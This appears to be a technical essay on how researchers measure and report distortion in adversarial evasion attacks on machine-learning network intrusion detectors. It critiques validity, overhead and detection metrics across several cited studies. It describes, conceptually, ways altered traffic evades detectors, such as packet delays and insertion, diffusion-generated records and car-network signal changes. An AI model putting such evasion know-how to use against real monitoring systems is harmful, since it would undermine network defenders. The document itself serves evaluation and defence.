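A record can be valid and still no longer describe an attack. Suppose a flood sends 10,000 packets a second, and an altered record describes the same flow at 5 packets a second. Its features could all be consistent with one another, and the classifier might label it benign. But a flow that slow may not overload anything, in which case the classifier is right. Sharma and Chen saw the same problem in images when PGD appeared to turn a handwritten 1 into a 3.

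In *A Critique on the (Mis)Use of Feature-Space Attacks for Adversarial Machine Learning*, Catillo, Pecchia and colleagues (2025) suspect that this happens often. They applied two popular attacks to normal and denial-of-service traffic, and argue that the resulting errors might come from distorting the traffic classes rather than from a real weakness in the classifier. They call their results an initial warning and advise extreme caution about conclusions drawn from feature-space attacks. Espindola and colleagues report that Catillo, Pecchia and Villano (2026) extended the criticism, in *Similarity Is Not Enough*, to records whose features contradict one another.

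If Catillo and colleagues are right, the problem also affects adversarial training, a common defence that adds altered records to the training data with their original labels. The classifier learns to raise an alarm at harmless traffic if an altered record no longer describes an attack, and learns to classify traffic that cannot occur if the record is impossible. In *Detection of Adversarial Examples by Adversarial Training*, Catillo, Pecchia and Villano (2025) examine whether training on FGSM records prepares a NIDS for attacks that alter the traffic itself.

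All four checks matter somewhat differently if the attacker has access to the NIDS. Espindola and colleagues note that editing a record after extraction assumes an adversary who can influence the record or the software that processes it. Such an attacker doesn't need packets that match the altered record, because the original packets have already carried out the attack. This threat is real, but it differs from that of an attacker who can only send traffic, and the success rate for one is a poor guide to the success rate for the other.

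### Does a limit on each feature keep traffic valid?

*Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection*, which tests a defence against FGSM and PGD on UNSW-NB15, claims that limiting the size of the changes guarantees that the records remain possible. Espindola and colleagues used the same two attacks, with the same kind of limit, on records from the same collection, and found that attacks on volume features almost always produced contradictions. The two papers use different features and scaling, so the exact percentages don't carry over, but a single contradictory record within the limit is enough to refute the claim.

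Categorical features are also a problem. The paper's 42 features include protocol information, and the small number of features suggests that the protocol occupies a single numbered column. If so, an attack can produce the same in-between values as in Raj and colleagues' study.

If every feature changes only slightly, a valid record may exist close by. In the 515-byte record, for example, raising the total from 5,000 to 5,150 bytes makes it agree with the mean. This moves one more column by only 0.0015 and lowers PSNR from 58.8 to 58.7 dB. The full size of the change depends on what happens to the packets. If each of them grows by 15 bytes, the shortest and longest packet lengths also rise by 0.01, and PSNR is at most 54.0 dB.

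The repaired record is a different input that the classifier might label correctly, so it has to be run through the classifier again. Sometimes no valid record within the budget makes the intended change. In the example with two 40-byte packets, a change of 0.01 in the packet count forces a change of 0.051 in the mean.

### Attacks that include the constraints

FGSM and DeepFool produce impossible records because they were designed for images, but researchers can make an attack follow the rules by adding constraints to its search. Koungni, Siracusa and Doriguzzi-Corin (2025), in *CPAD*, separate the features that an attack may change from those it may not. Their attack targets the most influential features it may change, then moves the altered record back into the region that satisfies the constraints. They tested it on password guessing, botnet traffic and two forms of denial of service,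 and report that the records stayed realistic, kept the characteristics of the attacks and evaded detection.

This result is good evidence against concluding from the invalid records that these classifiers are safe. It doesn't support the distortion measures, because it is the constraints that keep the records valid, not the distortion budget. The result also depends on how complete the list of constraints is. A method could satisfy all eight of Espindola and colleagues' relations and still produce the 515-byte record. Even when a record keeps the statistical characteristics of an attack, only a test with packets can establish whether traffic matching that record would carry out the attack.

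Moving a record back into the permitted region to satisfy the constraints changes it again, so the distortion has to be measured on the final record. If an attack may change the packet count by 0.01 and then recomputes the mean length, the maximum absolute distortion can be 0.051, about five times the stated budget. Capping every column at 0.01 would rule out that change, even though it only adds two 40-byte packets.

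## What the change costs the attacker and whether a detector would notice it

The size of a change to a record can be a poor guide to the effort of making it, as the two 40-byte packets illustrate, and it doesn't determine whether a monitor would detect the change. The attacker's effort depends on how far the traffic departs from what the attacker would otherwise have sent. A monitor has no access to that original traffic, so it can only compare what arrives with what usually arrives.

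### Does a larger distance mean a more expensive change?

Han, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detectors*, measured the attacker's overhead on botnet traffic. They extracted 10,000 malicious feature vectors and picked ten random targets for each, at Euclidean distances between 100 and 1,000. For each of the 100,000 pairs, a search program delayed packets and added new ones to bring the traffic's features as close to the target as it could. The overhead was the new duration divided by the old, plus the new volume divided by the old.

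The correlation between feature distance and overhead was 0.87, so a straight line accounts for about three quarters of the variation in overhead. As expected, moving a record further tended to take more delay or more packets. This result, measured on altered traffic that went through an extractor, is the best evidence for using feature distance as a substitute for overhead.

However, Han and colleagues kept only the pairs in which the traffic covered more than 70% of the distance to its target, and they don't state how many pairs remained. This filter excludes any pairs in which the traffic couldn't approach its target, where feature distance would be most misleading. The distances also vary by a factor of ten, and a wide range makes a high correlation easier to get, as it did in Fezza and colleagues' study of image ratings. The correlation is therefore less useful for comparing two attacks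 of similar size.

The result doesn't carry over to all three measures either. PSNR ranks changes in the same order as Euclidean distance when the number of features and the peak value are fixed, but Han and colleagues didn't test L1 distance or maximum absolute distortion. Their features can't have been on a 0–1 scale, because two records with 100 such features are at most 10 apart in Euclidean distance. On a wider scale, a few features with large values may have dominated the distance.

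They also report what their attack cost in seconds and bandwidth:

| Malicious traffic | Quantity | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet scan | Duration | 0.795 s | 2.364 s |
| Port scan | Duration | 6.55 s | 26.89 s |
| Password guessing | Duration | 2.83 s | 11.26 s |
| Fuzzing (sending malformed input) | Duration | 3.81 s | 2.90 s |
| Distributed denial of service | Bandwidth | 107 Mbps | 68 Mbps |

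The port scan still made all 4,810 of its probes and found the same three open ports. It took four times as long, but someone scanning for open ports may not care about 20 seconds. The flood lost 36% of the bandwidth it needs to overload its target, so although this was the smaller relative change, it may well have harmed the attack more. Han and colleagues couldn't test the effect on the target because they had no details of that system.

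### Features that a sender can't change

To defend against their own attack, Han and colleagues scored each feature by how far altered traffic could move it towards its target, then removed the features that moved most easily. This cut the evasion rate by more than half in most cases. PSNR, L1 distance and maximum distortion don't measure how easily each feature can be moved.

elShehaby and Matrawy (2024), in *A Novel Perturb-ability Score to Mitigate Evasion Adversarial Attacks on Flow-Based ML-NIDS*, give each feature a score from 0 (extremely hard to change through real traffic) to 1 (changeable). A sender can easily lengthen the longest gap between outgoing packets. Changing the destination address would send the attack to the wrong machine, and the mean size of the packets that come back is largely up to the other side.

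The score is the geometric mean of five components, so one zero makes the whole score zero. Three of them work as follows:

- The first is 0 for protocols, addresses, ports and other fields that the connection needs in order to function, and 1 for everything else.
- The second depends on how many values the feature can take. It rises from 0.5 for a yes/no flag to 1 for a feature with 255 values or more.
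- The third is 0.5 + 0.5 / 2ᵏ for a feature that is correlated with k others. The reasoning is that an attack may want to push correlated features in incompatible directions, and each extra feature halves the chance that the directions agree.

A timing feature with thousands of possible values and four correlated features gets 0.53 for the third component. If the other four components are 1, its score is the fifth root of 0.53, or 0.88. A yes/no flag with the same correlations would score 0.77. elShehaby and Matrawy keep the effect of correlations small because some attacks don't follow the classifier's gradients, so conflicting gradients affect them less.

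The score records whether a sender can change a feature, but not how much the change would burden the sender. A delay of one second gets the same score as a delay of one hour because both change the same feature.

Debicha, Kenaza and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation*, sort traffic features into three groups by how much the sender controls them, instead of using a score. The sender can directly change the flow's duration and the number of packets and bytes sent. Total packets, total bytes and the packet rates depend partly on those features. The sender can't change the protocol, the ports, or the number of packets and bytes that come back.

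The rate at which packets come back is a less obvious case in the middle group, because the sender can change it even though it describes the other machine's traffic. Suppose the other machine returns 8 packets in 4 seconds. If the sender stretches the exchange to 5 seconds, the return rate falls from 2 packets a second to 1.6, although the same 8 packets came back.

### Putting a price on each change

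Lowd and Meek's weighted L1 distance can measure changes to traffic, with each feature weighted by how undesirable a unit of change is to the attacker. If feature i has weight cᵢ in its original units, its weight after min-max scaling is cᵢRᵢ, where Rᵢ is the width of the feature's range.

Using L1 distance without weights therefore implies how much a change in each feature counts relative to the others. If durations run from 0 to 120 seconds and packet counts from 0 to 200,000, a change across either full range counts as 1, so a second of delay counts as much as 1,667 extra packets. If the dataset gains one exchange that lasts 1,200 seconds, a second counts as much as only 167 packets, even though nothing has changed for the attacker.

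Even with sensible weights, the distance counts increases and decreases equally, although adding packets may be easy while removing the packets that carry the attack defeats its purpose.

L1 distance can also count the same action more than once. One extra packet can change the packet count, the total bytes, the mean length and the packet rate, and L1 adds up all four changes even though the attacker sent only one packet. It makes more sense to assign weights to actions, such as sending a packet or waiting a second, than to columns. Han and colleagues limit their attack in roughly this way, by capping the number of added packets relative to the original number and the elapsed time relative to the original time.

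Such limits mean the same thing however the dataset is scaled, but someone still has to decide how many packets should count the same as one second. That depends on the attack, as the port scan and the flood illustrate, so no single set of weights will suit all malicious traffic.

### One byte in 20,000

Even a percentage can make a change look small if it measures the wrong quantity. *Adversarial Attacks Against Network Intrusion Detection in IoT Systems* (Qiu, Dong and colleagues, 2020) reports an average success rate of 94.31% against Kitsune after modifying less than 0.005% of the bytes in the malicious packets, or fewer than one byte in 20,000.

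Some of their changes hardly affect a byte count. They lengthened some packets, which adds bytes, but changed only the arrival time of others. In a second experiment, they tried to make Kitsune raise false alarms by dropping packets from an ordinary video stream. Dropping half of the packets doubles the average gap between the rest, and at that rate Kitsune flagged almost everything. It is unclear how to count a dropped packet in a percentage of modified bytes.

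Han and colleagues altered a port scan only by delaying its packets and inserting others. The contents of the original packets stayed the same, so the share of original bytes modified was 0%, but the scan took four times as long.

The changes were not small when measured by Kitsune's anomaly scores either. Most of the malicious packets in Qiu and colleagues' test scored around 10 before the attack, which had to bring them below a threshold of 1. Kitsune computes running statistics over a stream of packets, so delaying one packet can also alter the records of later ones. The 0.005% figure fairly describes how little content changed, but the records could still have changed substantially.

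### What "imperceptible" means when nobody is looking

Papers on traffic still call changes imperceptible, though they mean different things by it. elShehaby and Matrawy argue that altered traffic features don't need to look almost the same as the originals, but the attack must keep its meaning. Changes made through real traffic can therefore be much larger than those in images. *NetDiffuser* uses the word for records that are statistically close to real ones, without limiting how much any single record can change.

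Both positions make sense if the observer is a monitor. It can miss a large change if the new record is ordinary, and it can flag a small one that breaks a pattern nearly all traffic follows.

The Mahalanobis distance is a simple way to measure this. It divides the movement in each direction by how much ordinary records vary in that direction. For a change δ, it is

D = √(δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ),

where Σ is the covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each feature and the covariance of each pair. For two standardised features with correlation ρ, this becomes

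D² = (δ₁² − 2ρδ₁δ₂ + δ₂²) / (1 − ρ²).

Suppose the two features are packets and bytes sent, and their correlation is 0.99. Here are two changes of one standard deviation in each:

| Change | PSNR (peak 1) | L1 distance | Maximum absolute distortion | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both features rise (+1, +1) | 0 dB | 2 | 1 | 1.0 |
| One rises, one falls (+1, −1) | 0 dB | 2 | 1 | 14.1 |

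Only the Mahalanobis distance separates the two changes, which both have a Euclidean length of 1.41. In ordinary traffic, records with more packets usually have more bytes too, and rarely have far fewer. The standard deviation is therefore 1.41 along the direction in which both features rise, but only 0.1 perpendicular to it. This makes the change that raises both features 1.0 standard deviation long, and the change to more packets and far fewer bytes 14.1 standard deviations long.

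A monitor has no access to δ, so in practice it applies the formula to the difference between the record and the average record. This can reverse the result. If the original record is at (−1, −1), its distance from the average is 1.0, and the change (+1, +1) moves it exactly to the average, at distance 0. The altered record is then less unusual than the original, whatever its PSNR.

The Mahalanobis distance also avoids the trouble with units, because converting seconds to microseconds doesn't change it. One weakness is that duplicate columns break it. If two columns always hold the same byte total, their correlation is 1 and Σ has no inverse. Some software then uses a pseudo-inverse, which ignores any direction in which ordinary records don't vary. Adding 1 to one column and subtracting 1 from the other would give a distance of 0, so a record whose two byte totals contradict each other would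 look ordinary.

The second weakness is that the distance works well only when the records form a single cluster around their average. If half the exchanges are short and half are long, the average lies in between, where there may be no records. An exchange of medium length would then get a low distance even though the monitor has never recorded one.

### Catching altered records by their neighbours

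In *MANDA*, Wang, Chen and colleagues built a detector that can handle separate groups of records. It sits in front of the NIDS and combines two tests. The first uses the structure of known records to decide whether a new one belongs with benign or malicious traffic, and treats the record as suspicious if the classifier gives a different answer. The second adds a little random noise to the record and checks whether the classifier's answer becomes unstable, since many attacks stop just past the boundary between two labels.

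They tried it on denial-of-service and normal records from NSL-KDD, with each changeable feature limited to 5% of its range. For comparison, they ran Artifact, an older detector that combines the density of nearby records with the neural network's own uncertainty. These are the shares of altered records that each method caught when it wrongly flagged 5% of clean ones:

| Detector | FGSM | BIM | Carlini and Wagner |
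|---|---|---|---|
| First test alone (neighbours) | 94.0% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| Second test alone (noise) | 17.3% | 27.9% | 71.0% |
| Both tests (MANDA) | 92.9% | 98.0% | 95.9% |
| Artifact | 12.6% | 14.8% | 28.1% |

(The paper's headline figure of 98.41% for MANDA appears in its results as the first test alone, against BIM.)

The paper lists the same L2 distance, 1.58, for all three attacks at this setting, so their PSNR on the same features is also the same. But the noise test caught 17% of the altered records from one attack and 71% of those from another, so attacks with equal distortion aren't always equally easy to detect.

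The detection rates also depend on how many false alarms the operator will accept. If the operator accepts false alarms on 15% of clean records instead of 5%, Artifact catches between 96% and 98% of altered records and looks almost as good as MANDA. Even 5% means many false alarms on a busy network. Half of the records in Wang and colleagues' tests were altered. If only 100 in a million were, MANDA would catch about 96 of them at its rate for Carlini and Wagner's attack, but it would also raise nearly 50,000 false alarms. About one alarm in 520 would then be genuine, and an operator might well ignore it.

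Wang and colleagues also tested attacks that push a record further past the boundary, so that noise no longer changes the classifier's output. As they expected, the noise test became less reliable, but the combined detector held up because the neighbour test improved slightly. They didn't test an attack designed to fool the neighbour test. They assume that a malicious record must stay near other malicious records to keep its essential properties, and that one moved in among benign records is no longer an attack. That may be true of some traffic, but if a working attack can produce ordinary-looking records, the assumption makes the detector look safer than it is.

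### Records designed to resemble real traffic

*NetDiffuser* challenges detectors of this kind with an attack that uses a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic records by removing the noise in steps. The attack makes its changes between those steps, so the model keeps moving the record back towards real data.

The paper measures detection by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a detector finds a random altered record more suspicious than a random clean one. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. These are the results for FGSM, with and without the diffusion model, against a neural network with one hidden layer:

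| Dataset | Artifact, plain FGSM | Artifact, with diffusion | MANDA, plain FGSM | MANDA, with diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 | 0.999 | 0.502 | 0.918 | 0.758 |
| CICIDS2017 | 0.990 | 0.525 | 0.890 | 0.858 |
| CICDDoS2019 | 0.941 | 0.632 | 0.993 | 0.922 |

Artifact does little better than chance on two of the three datasets, while MANDA's score falls much less. According to the abstract, detection falls by at least 0.267, but in the paper's tables 0.267 is MANDA's largest fall, and in one case its score rises slightly, from 0.9976 to 0.9988.

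The comparison also favors the diffusion model, because plain FGSM had a budget of 0.3, and moving features by 30% of their range is bound to look odd. The results don't show how the method compares with plain FGSM at a smaller budget.

Staying close to real data made the attack weaker against the classifier alone. On UNSW-NB15, plain FGSM cut the same network's accuracy from 89.1% to 16.4%, while the diffusion version cut it only to 65.7%. After MANDA removed the records it flagged, the diffusion version was the stronger attack, with accuracy on the remaining records at 62.2% for plain FGSM and 46.8% for the diffusion version. *NetDiffuser* calculates its success rates from the accuracy after this filtering, which gives 30.2% for plain FGSM and 47.5% for the diffusion version. Without MANDA, the same formula would give 81.6% and 26.3%.

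The MANDA filter made the NIDS less accurate on the diffusion records. This can only happen if it discarded a larger share of the records that the classifier labelled correctly than of those it got wrong. The defence therefore caused part of the attack's reported success.

The paper argues that a moderate drop in accuracy is also less likely to alarm network operators. But operators don't know the true labels of live traffic, so they can't measure the drop. They might notice an unusual number of alerts instead.

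The two papers report opposite rankings of the detectors MANDA and Artifact. Wang and colleagues found that MANDA did better on CICIDS2017 records altered by FGSM, with an AUC of 0.964 against 0.922 for Artifact. *NetDiffuser* reports 0.890 for MANDA and 0.990 for Artifact, and suggests that differences in preprocessing and implementation explain the reversal. The attacks also differed greatly in strength, which could matter as much.

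### Two ways to compare whole datasets

*NetDiffuser* uses two measures to check that its records resemble real ones. Both compare two collections of records and equal 0 when the collections are identical. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that the records in one collection would have to move to match the other. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) transforms the records with a function called a kernel and compares the averages of the two transformed collections.

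For FGSM on UNSW-NB15, the diffusion model reduced the Wasserstein distance from 0.152 to 0.019 and MMD from 0.490 to 0.004. But the two measures can rank attacks differently. On CICDDoS2019, with a convolutional network as the target, plain PGD was closer to real traffic by Wasserstein distance (0.037 against 0.103 for the diffusion version), but the diffusion version was closer by MMD (0.096 against 0.134). This may be because the diffusion version moved a few records a long way. That would raise the Wasserstein distance in proportion to how far they moved, while the kernels most often used in MMD hardly distinguish far from very far.

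Neither measure shows how much an individual record changed. Suppose two records have a single feature, with values 0.2 and 0.8, and an attack swaps the values. The collection is the same as before, so both distances are 0, but each record has moved by 0.6 and the PSNR is 4.4 dB. The Wasserstein distance can never exceed the average size of the changes, provided that both use the same distance between records, because moving every record to its altered version is one way to turn the first collection into the second. Small changes to every record therefore guarantee a similar collection, even if some of the altered records contain inconsistent values.

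## Reporting distortion over a test set, and judging someone else's report

A study may alter thousands of records, so the analyst has to summarize thousands of PSNRs, L1 distances and maximum distortions in a few numbers. Most papers report means. A mean can hide a few very large changes, and it depends heavily on which records the analyst included.

### From one record to thousands

A sound procedure has four steps:

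1. Fix the scaling and the peak on unaltered data before running any attack, and apply them to both versions of each record.
2. Compute all three measures for every record, using the final version that the classifier received.
3. Label each record: the classifier was already wrong, the attack succeeded, or the attack failed.
4. Report the success rate at several budgets, with the median and the upper percentiles of each measure beside it, and state which records they cover.

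An analyst can easily miss distortion by scaling the original and altered datasets separately, each by its own minimum and maximum. If an attack doubles the duration of every exchange, the scaled durations are identical in both datasets, so the measured distortion is zero.

PSNR falls as distortion grows, while L1 distance and maximum absolute distortion rise. The 95th percentile of L1 distance should therefore be reported with the 5th percentile of PSNR, since both describe records that changed a lot. The 95th percentile of PSNR describes a record that hardly changed.

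The analyst also has to decide whether one input is a packet, a flow or a whole attack. A flood can produce 990 flow records while a password-guessing attempt produces 10. If the flood records have a PSNR of 50 dB and the password-guessing records 20 dB, the mean is 49.7 dB, which hides the much greater distortion in the password-guessing records. Reporting each type of attack separately avoids this. Burkard and Lagesse (2019) make a similar point about handwritten digits in *Can Intelligent Hyperparameter Selection Improve Resistance to Adversarial Examples?* They argue against comparing an attack between similar digits with one between dissimilar digits, because a 3 looks more like an 8 than like a 4.

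### The mean PSNR and the PSNR of the mean

Two inputs on a 0–1 scale with MSEs of 0.01 and 0.000001 have PSNRs of 20 and 60 dB, so their mean PSNR is 40 dB. But their mean MSE is 0.0050005, which corresponds to a PSNR of only 23 dB. Both calculations are correct, and a paper could report either result as "average PSNR".

They differ because PSNR is logarithmic. Averaging decibels is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the MSEs, which is 0.0001 here, and converting that. The gap between the two results is

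mean PSNR − PSNR of the mean MSE = 10 log10(arithmetic mean of the MSEs / geometric mean of the MSEs).

The arithmetic mean is never smaller than the geometric mean, so averaging decibels gives a higher PSNR than averaging errors, unless every input has the same MSE, in which case the two are equal. If the MSEs follow an exponential distribution, with many small values and a few large ones, the gap is about 2.5 dB in a large test set. That can reverse the ranking of two attacks if one paper averages decibels and the other averages errors.

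Video engineers face the same choice with frames. In a PSNR method for video clips, NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, pools the squared error over the chosen part of the clip and converts it to decibels once. (The method also corrects for overall differences in brightness and contrast first, so a uniform brightening would not count as an error at all.)

Percentiles mostly avoid the problem. Sorting inputs by MSE puts them in the same order as sorting them by PSNR, only reversed, so the middle input is the same either way. Here is a set of 100 records in which 90 have a PSNR of 50 dB and 10 have a PSNR of 20 dB:

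| Summary | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean PSNR | 47 dB |
| PSNR of the mean MSE | 30 dB |
| Median PSNR | 50 dB |
| 5th percentile of PSNR | 20 dB |

The last two rows describe actual records in the set, unlike either average. But reporting only the median would hide the 10 records that changed most.

A mean of maxima can mislead in the same way. If 99 records have a maximum absolute distortion of 0.01 and one has a maximum of 1.0, the mean is 0.0199. Someone who reads "maximum distortion 0.02" will assume that no feature changed by more than 0.02, when one feature changed by its entire range. The largest value over the whole test set, here 1.0, needs its own label.

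### Records that didn't change

An unchanged record has an infinite PSNR, so a single one makes the mean infinite. Unchanged records occur regularly in traffic data, because rounding can undo a small change to a packet count and an attack may not modify a record that the classifier already misclassifies.

Analysts can avoid the infinite PSNR of unchanged records by dropping those records or by capping PSNR, but the choice affects the mean. Suppose nine records have a PSNR of 30 dB and a tenth is unchanged. Without the tenth, the mean is 30 dB. With a cap of 100 dB it is 37 dB, and with a cap of 200 dB it is 47 dB. Adding a tiny constant to every MSE to avoid dividing by zero also caps PSNR, at 100 dB if the constant is 0.0000000001.

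Suresh, Nayak and Kalyani (2024), in *First line of defense*, avoid the infinity by averaging the inverse. For each input, they take the square root of the MSE and divide it by the peak. An unchanged input then contributes zero. They average these values over all N inputs and invert the result:

modified PSNR = 1 / [ (√MSE₁ / peak₁ + … + √MSE_N / peak_N) / N ].

The result is a plain ratio, so it must be converted to decibels before it can be compared with ordinary PSNRs. For the ten records above, with a peak of 1, the ratio is 35.1, and 20 log10 of that is 30.9 dB. For the pair with PSNRs of 20 and 60 dB, the ratio is 19.8, which converts to 25.9 dB. If the peak is the same throughout, the converted value always lies between the PSNR of the mean MSE and the mean PSNR.

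This solves the arithmetic problem, but unchanged inputs still make the distortion look smaller. If half of the records are unchanged, the modified PSNR is twice its value for the changed half alone, a gain of 6 dB.

The formula is awkward to use for traffic because its peak is the largest value in the particular image, averaged over the colour channels, rather than the width of the scale. If the peak were set the same way for flow records, an identical change would count ten times as much in a record whose largest scaled feature is 0.1 as in one whose largest is 1. Using the same fixed peak for every record avoids this.

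Suresh and colleagues redesigned the first layer of an image classifier to filter out adversarial noise, and they compare the modified PSNR before and after that layer. As printed, the formula takes the change from the layer's output but the peak from the original image. A layer that only halved every number would therefore double the modified PSNR, even though the noise would be just as large relative to the signal.

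### What to do with failed attacks

Suppose two attacks search for the smallest change that fools a classifier, and a researcher tries both on ten records. Attack A succeeds on all ten, with maximum distortions of 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.10. Attack B succeeds only on the three easiest records, where it needs 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04.

B needed a larger change than A on every record it solved, but its average distortion over successes is lower, at 0.03 compared with 0.055 for A. B's average is lower only because it failed on the seven difficult records, which A's average includes. Counting B's failures as zero change would be even more misleading, since it would reduce B's average to 0.009.

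Success rates at several budgets show what happened:

| Budget | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 20% | 10% |
| 0.04 | 40% | 30% |
| 0.10 | 100% | 30% |

Another valid option is to treat each failure as needing more than the largest budget tested. The median for A is then 0.055, while B has no median to report because it fails on most records. A researcher can also compare the attacks on the three records where both succeeded. A's average distortion there is 0.02 and B's is 0.03. This comparison is fair, but it covers only easy records.

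Burkard and Lagesse avoided the problem when they studied how the settings used to train a network affect the distance to the nearest adversarial example. They chose Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack partly because it succeeded every time on their digits, so they could compare distances across networks without worrying about which images had dropped out. Few attacks on traffic will succeed every time once they have to produce valid records.

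A fixed-step attack such as FGSM moves nearly every feature by ε whether or not it succeeds, so the researcher can learn almost nothing about failures from its average distortion. The researcher has to run the attack again at each budget, and the success rate may fall as the budget rises, as Espindola and colleagues found on traffic records.

A report should put records that the classifier got wrong before the attack in a separate group. If they count as successes with zero distortion, any attack on a poor classifier will look more effective and subtler than it is.

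### An attack ranked by its own measure

An attack that searches for the smallest L1 distance has an advantage in any ranking by L1, as it did in Chen and colleagues' comparison. A ranking is more convincing if it holds on measures that none of the attacks optimised. For traffic, these could include the added delay or the share of valid records.

An attack's settings also affect the distortion it produces. Carlini and Wagner's attack has a parameter for how confidently the classifier must give the wrong answer. Burkard and Lagesse set it to zero to find the shortest distance. A higher setting pushes the input further past the boundary and makes the distortion larger, but papers often report the setting only in an appendix.

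### Reading the automotive study

*Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation* is a good study to practise on because it gives a distortion beside nearly every detection rate. The researchers altered malicious packets on a car's internal network and tested them on six detectors. They measured distortion by aggregate perturbation (AP), the average of each malicious packet's largest change.

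The researchers clearly state that they scale each physical signal by dividing it by the largest number its bits can hold. A change of 0.17 in an 8-bit signal is therefore about 43 of 255 steps. They also round altered signals to whole numbers so the changes fit the packet format.

They used DeepFool and two versions of BIM, the iterated form of FGSM. One version shrinks its step each time ("decay"), and the other limits the Euclidean length of each step ("L2"). These are the averages over all detectors and types of malicious traffic, with the drop in detection in percentage points:

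| What the attacker knows | Decay BIM: AP, drop | L2 BIM: AP, drop | DeepFool: AP, drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector itself | 0.02, 7.8 | 0.08, 20.1 | 0.17, 30.9 |
| Only its training data | 0.02, 0.8 | 0.08, 5.7 | 0.17, 10.4 |
| Neither, but has data from a similar source | 0.01, 2.0 | 0.05, 5.2 | 0.15, 10.4 |

The first two rows show the same distortions because they use the same packets. The researchers altered each packet to evade one detector, then tested it on that detector and on the other five. DeepFool's packets cut detection by 30.9 points on the detector they were built for and by 10.4 points on the others. The size of the changes can't explain that difference, so this is solid evidence that knowing the exact detector matters.

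It is tempting to read along the rows and conclude that larger changes evade better. The detailed results, here for attackers who know the detector, don't support that as a rule:

| Malicious traffic | Detector | Attack | AP | Detection before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False engine speed | Single-packet network | L2 BIM | 0.68 | 100%, 100% |
| False engine speed | Single-packet network | DeepFool | 0.0 | 100%, 15% |
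| One signal drifts to a new value | Small recurrent network | L2 BIM | 0.13 | 63%, 17% |
| One signal drifts to a new value | Small recurrent network | DeepFool | 0.25 | 63%, 24% |
| Replayed packets | Small recurrent network | DeepFool | 0.16 | 27%, 9% |
| Random values | Small recurrent network | DeepFool | 0.79 | 89%, 29% |

For packets with false engine speeds, an average change of 0.68 achieved nothing, while an average change reported as 0.0 hid 85% of the packets. The 0.0 means less than 0.005, and one step in an 8-bit signal is about 0.004, so the change was tiny but not necessarily zero.

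The paper leaves open how failed packets enter the average, but the same rows help answer this. L2 BIM hid none of the false engine speeds, yet its AP is 0.68, so at least in that case the average must include failed changes. Because the printed algorithms return no packet after a failure, it isn't clear which version of those packets the researchers measured.

Packets that needed no change also seem to count as malicious packets in the average, which pulls it down. In one replay attack, the single-packet network detected none of the packets, and the AP is 0.0 for all three algorithms. The other five detectors also scored exactly as before, which suggests that the algorithms left those packets unchanged.

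This makes APs hard to compare across types of traffic. The recurrent network detected only 27% of the replayed packets before the attack. If the attack left the other 73% unchanged, the average change to the detected packets was about 0.16 / 0.27 = 0.6. The same calculation gives about 0.9 for random values. The reported APs of 0.16 and 0.79 differ by a factor of five, but the average changes to the attacked packets may have differed by a factor of only 1.5.

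AP has another ambiguity. Some signals are yes/no flags, and flipping one counts as a change of 1. An AP of 0.17 could mean that every packet changed by 0.17, or that 17 packets in 100 had a flag flipped and the rest stayed the same. Percentiles would distinguish the two. A reader also can't calculate PSNR or L1 distance from AP, because both require the changes to the other signals in each packet.

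A large AP can even mean that the adversarial change has cancelled the attack. In several cases where one signal drifted to a new value, the researchers found that the altered packets ended up close to what the car would have sent anyway. These packets evade detection, so some of the reported drop in detection comes from packets that had become harmless. The paper shows example plots but doesn't give the share of evading packets affected. The researchers had no test vehicle and leave a fuller measurement to future work.

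The study shows that altered packets can evade these detectors on recorded traffic, and that success depends strongly on the detector and the data. To judge how small the successful changes were, a reader would need separate distortion distributions for packets that evaded, packets that failed and packets that needed no change. It would also help to know the number of signals per packet and the share of evading packets that kept their effect. Reporting the changes in physical units would be harder, because car manufacturers often keep the meaning of each signal secret and the researchers had to infer the signals from how the bits behaved.

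### What a traffic report should contain

In *Evaluation and Detection of Adversarial Attacks in ML-based NIDS*, Alatwi (2024) lists the absence of standardised metrics among the gaps in this field. The thesis plots evasion rate against an "unrealism index", which at least keeps success and validity on the same page. The entries below go further. They belong beside the success rates at each budget, with a separate set for each type of malicious traffic:

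| Entry | What to give | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | The method, and each feature's range or standard deviation | What does a change of 0.01 mean? |
| Peak | The value used to compute PSNR | What is the error compared with? |
| n | The number of columns after encoding, and how many the attack could change | How much do unchanged columns dilute the average? |
| Features changed | Median and 95th percentile | Did the attack alter a few features or nearly all of them? |
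| PSNR | Median and 5th percentile | How large is the average squared change? |
| L1 distance | Median and 95th percentile, as a sum | How much change is there in total? |
| Maximum absolute distortion | Median, 95th percentile and largest value in the set | How far did any one feature move? |
| Largest changes in physical units | Seconds, packets and bytes, with the original values | Would a network engineer call this small? |
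| Valid records | The share that passed, and the rules applied | Could real traffic produce these records? |
| Packet overhead | Added packets, bytes and delay, relative to the original | What would the change cost the sender? |
| Detector result | The share of altered records caught, at a stated false-alarm rate | Does the altered traffic stand out? |
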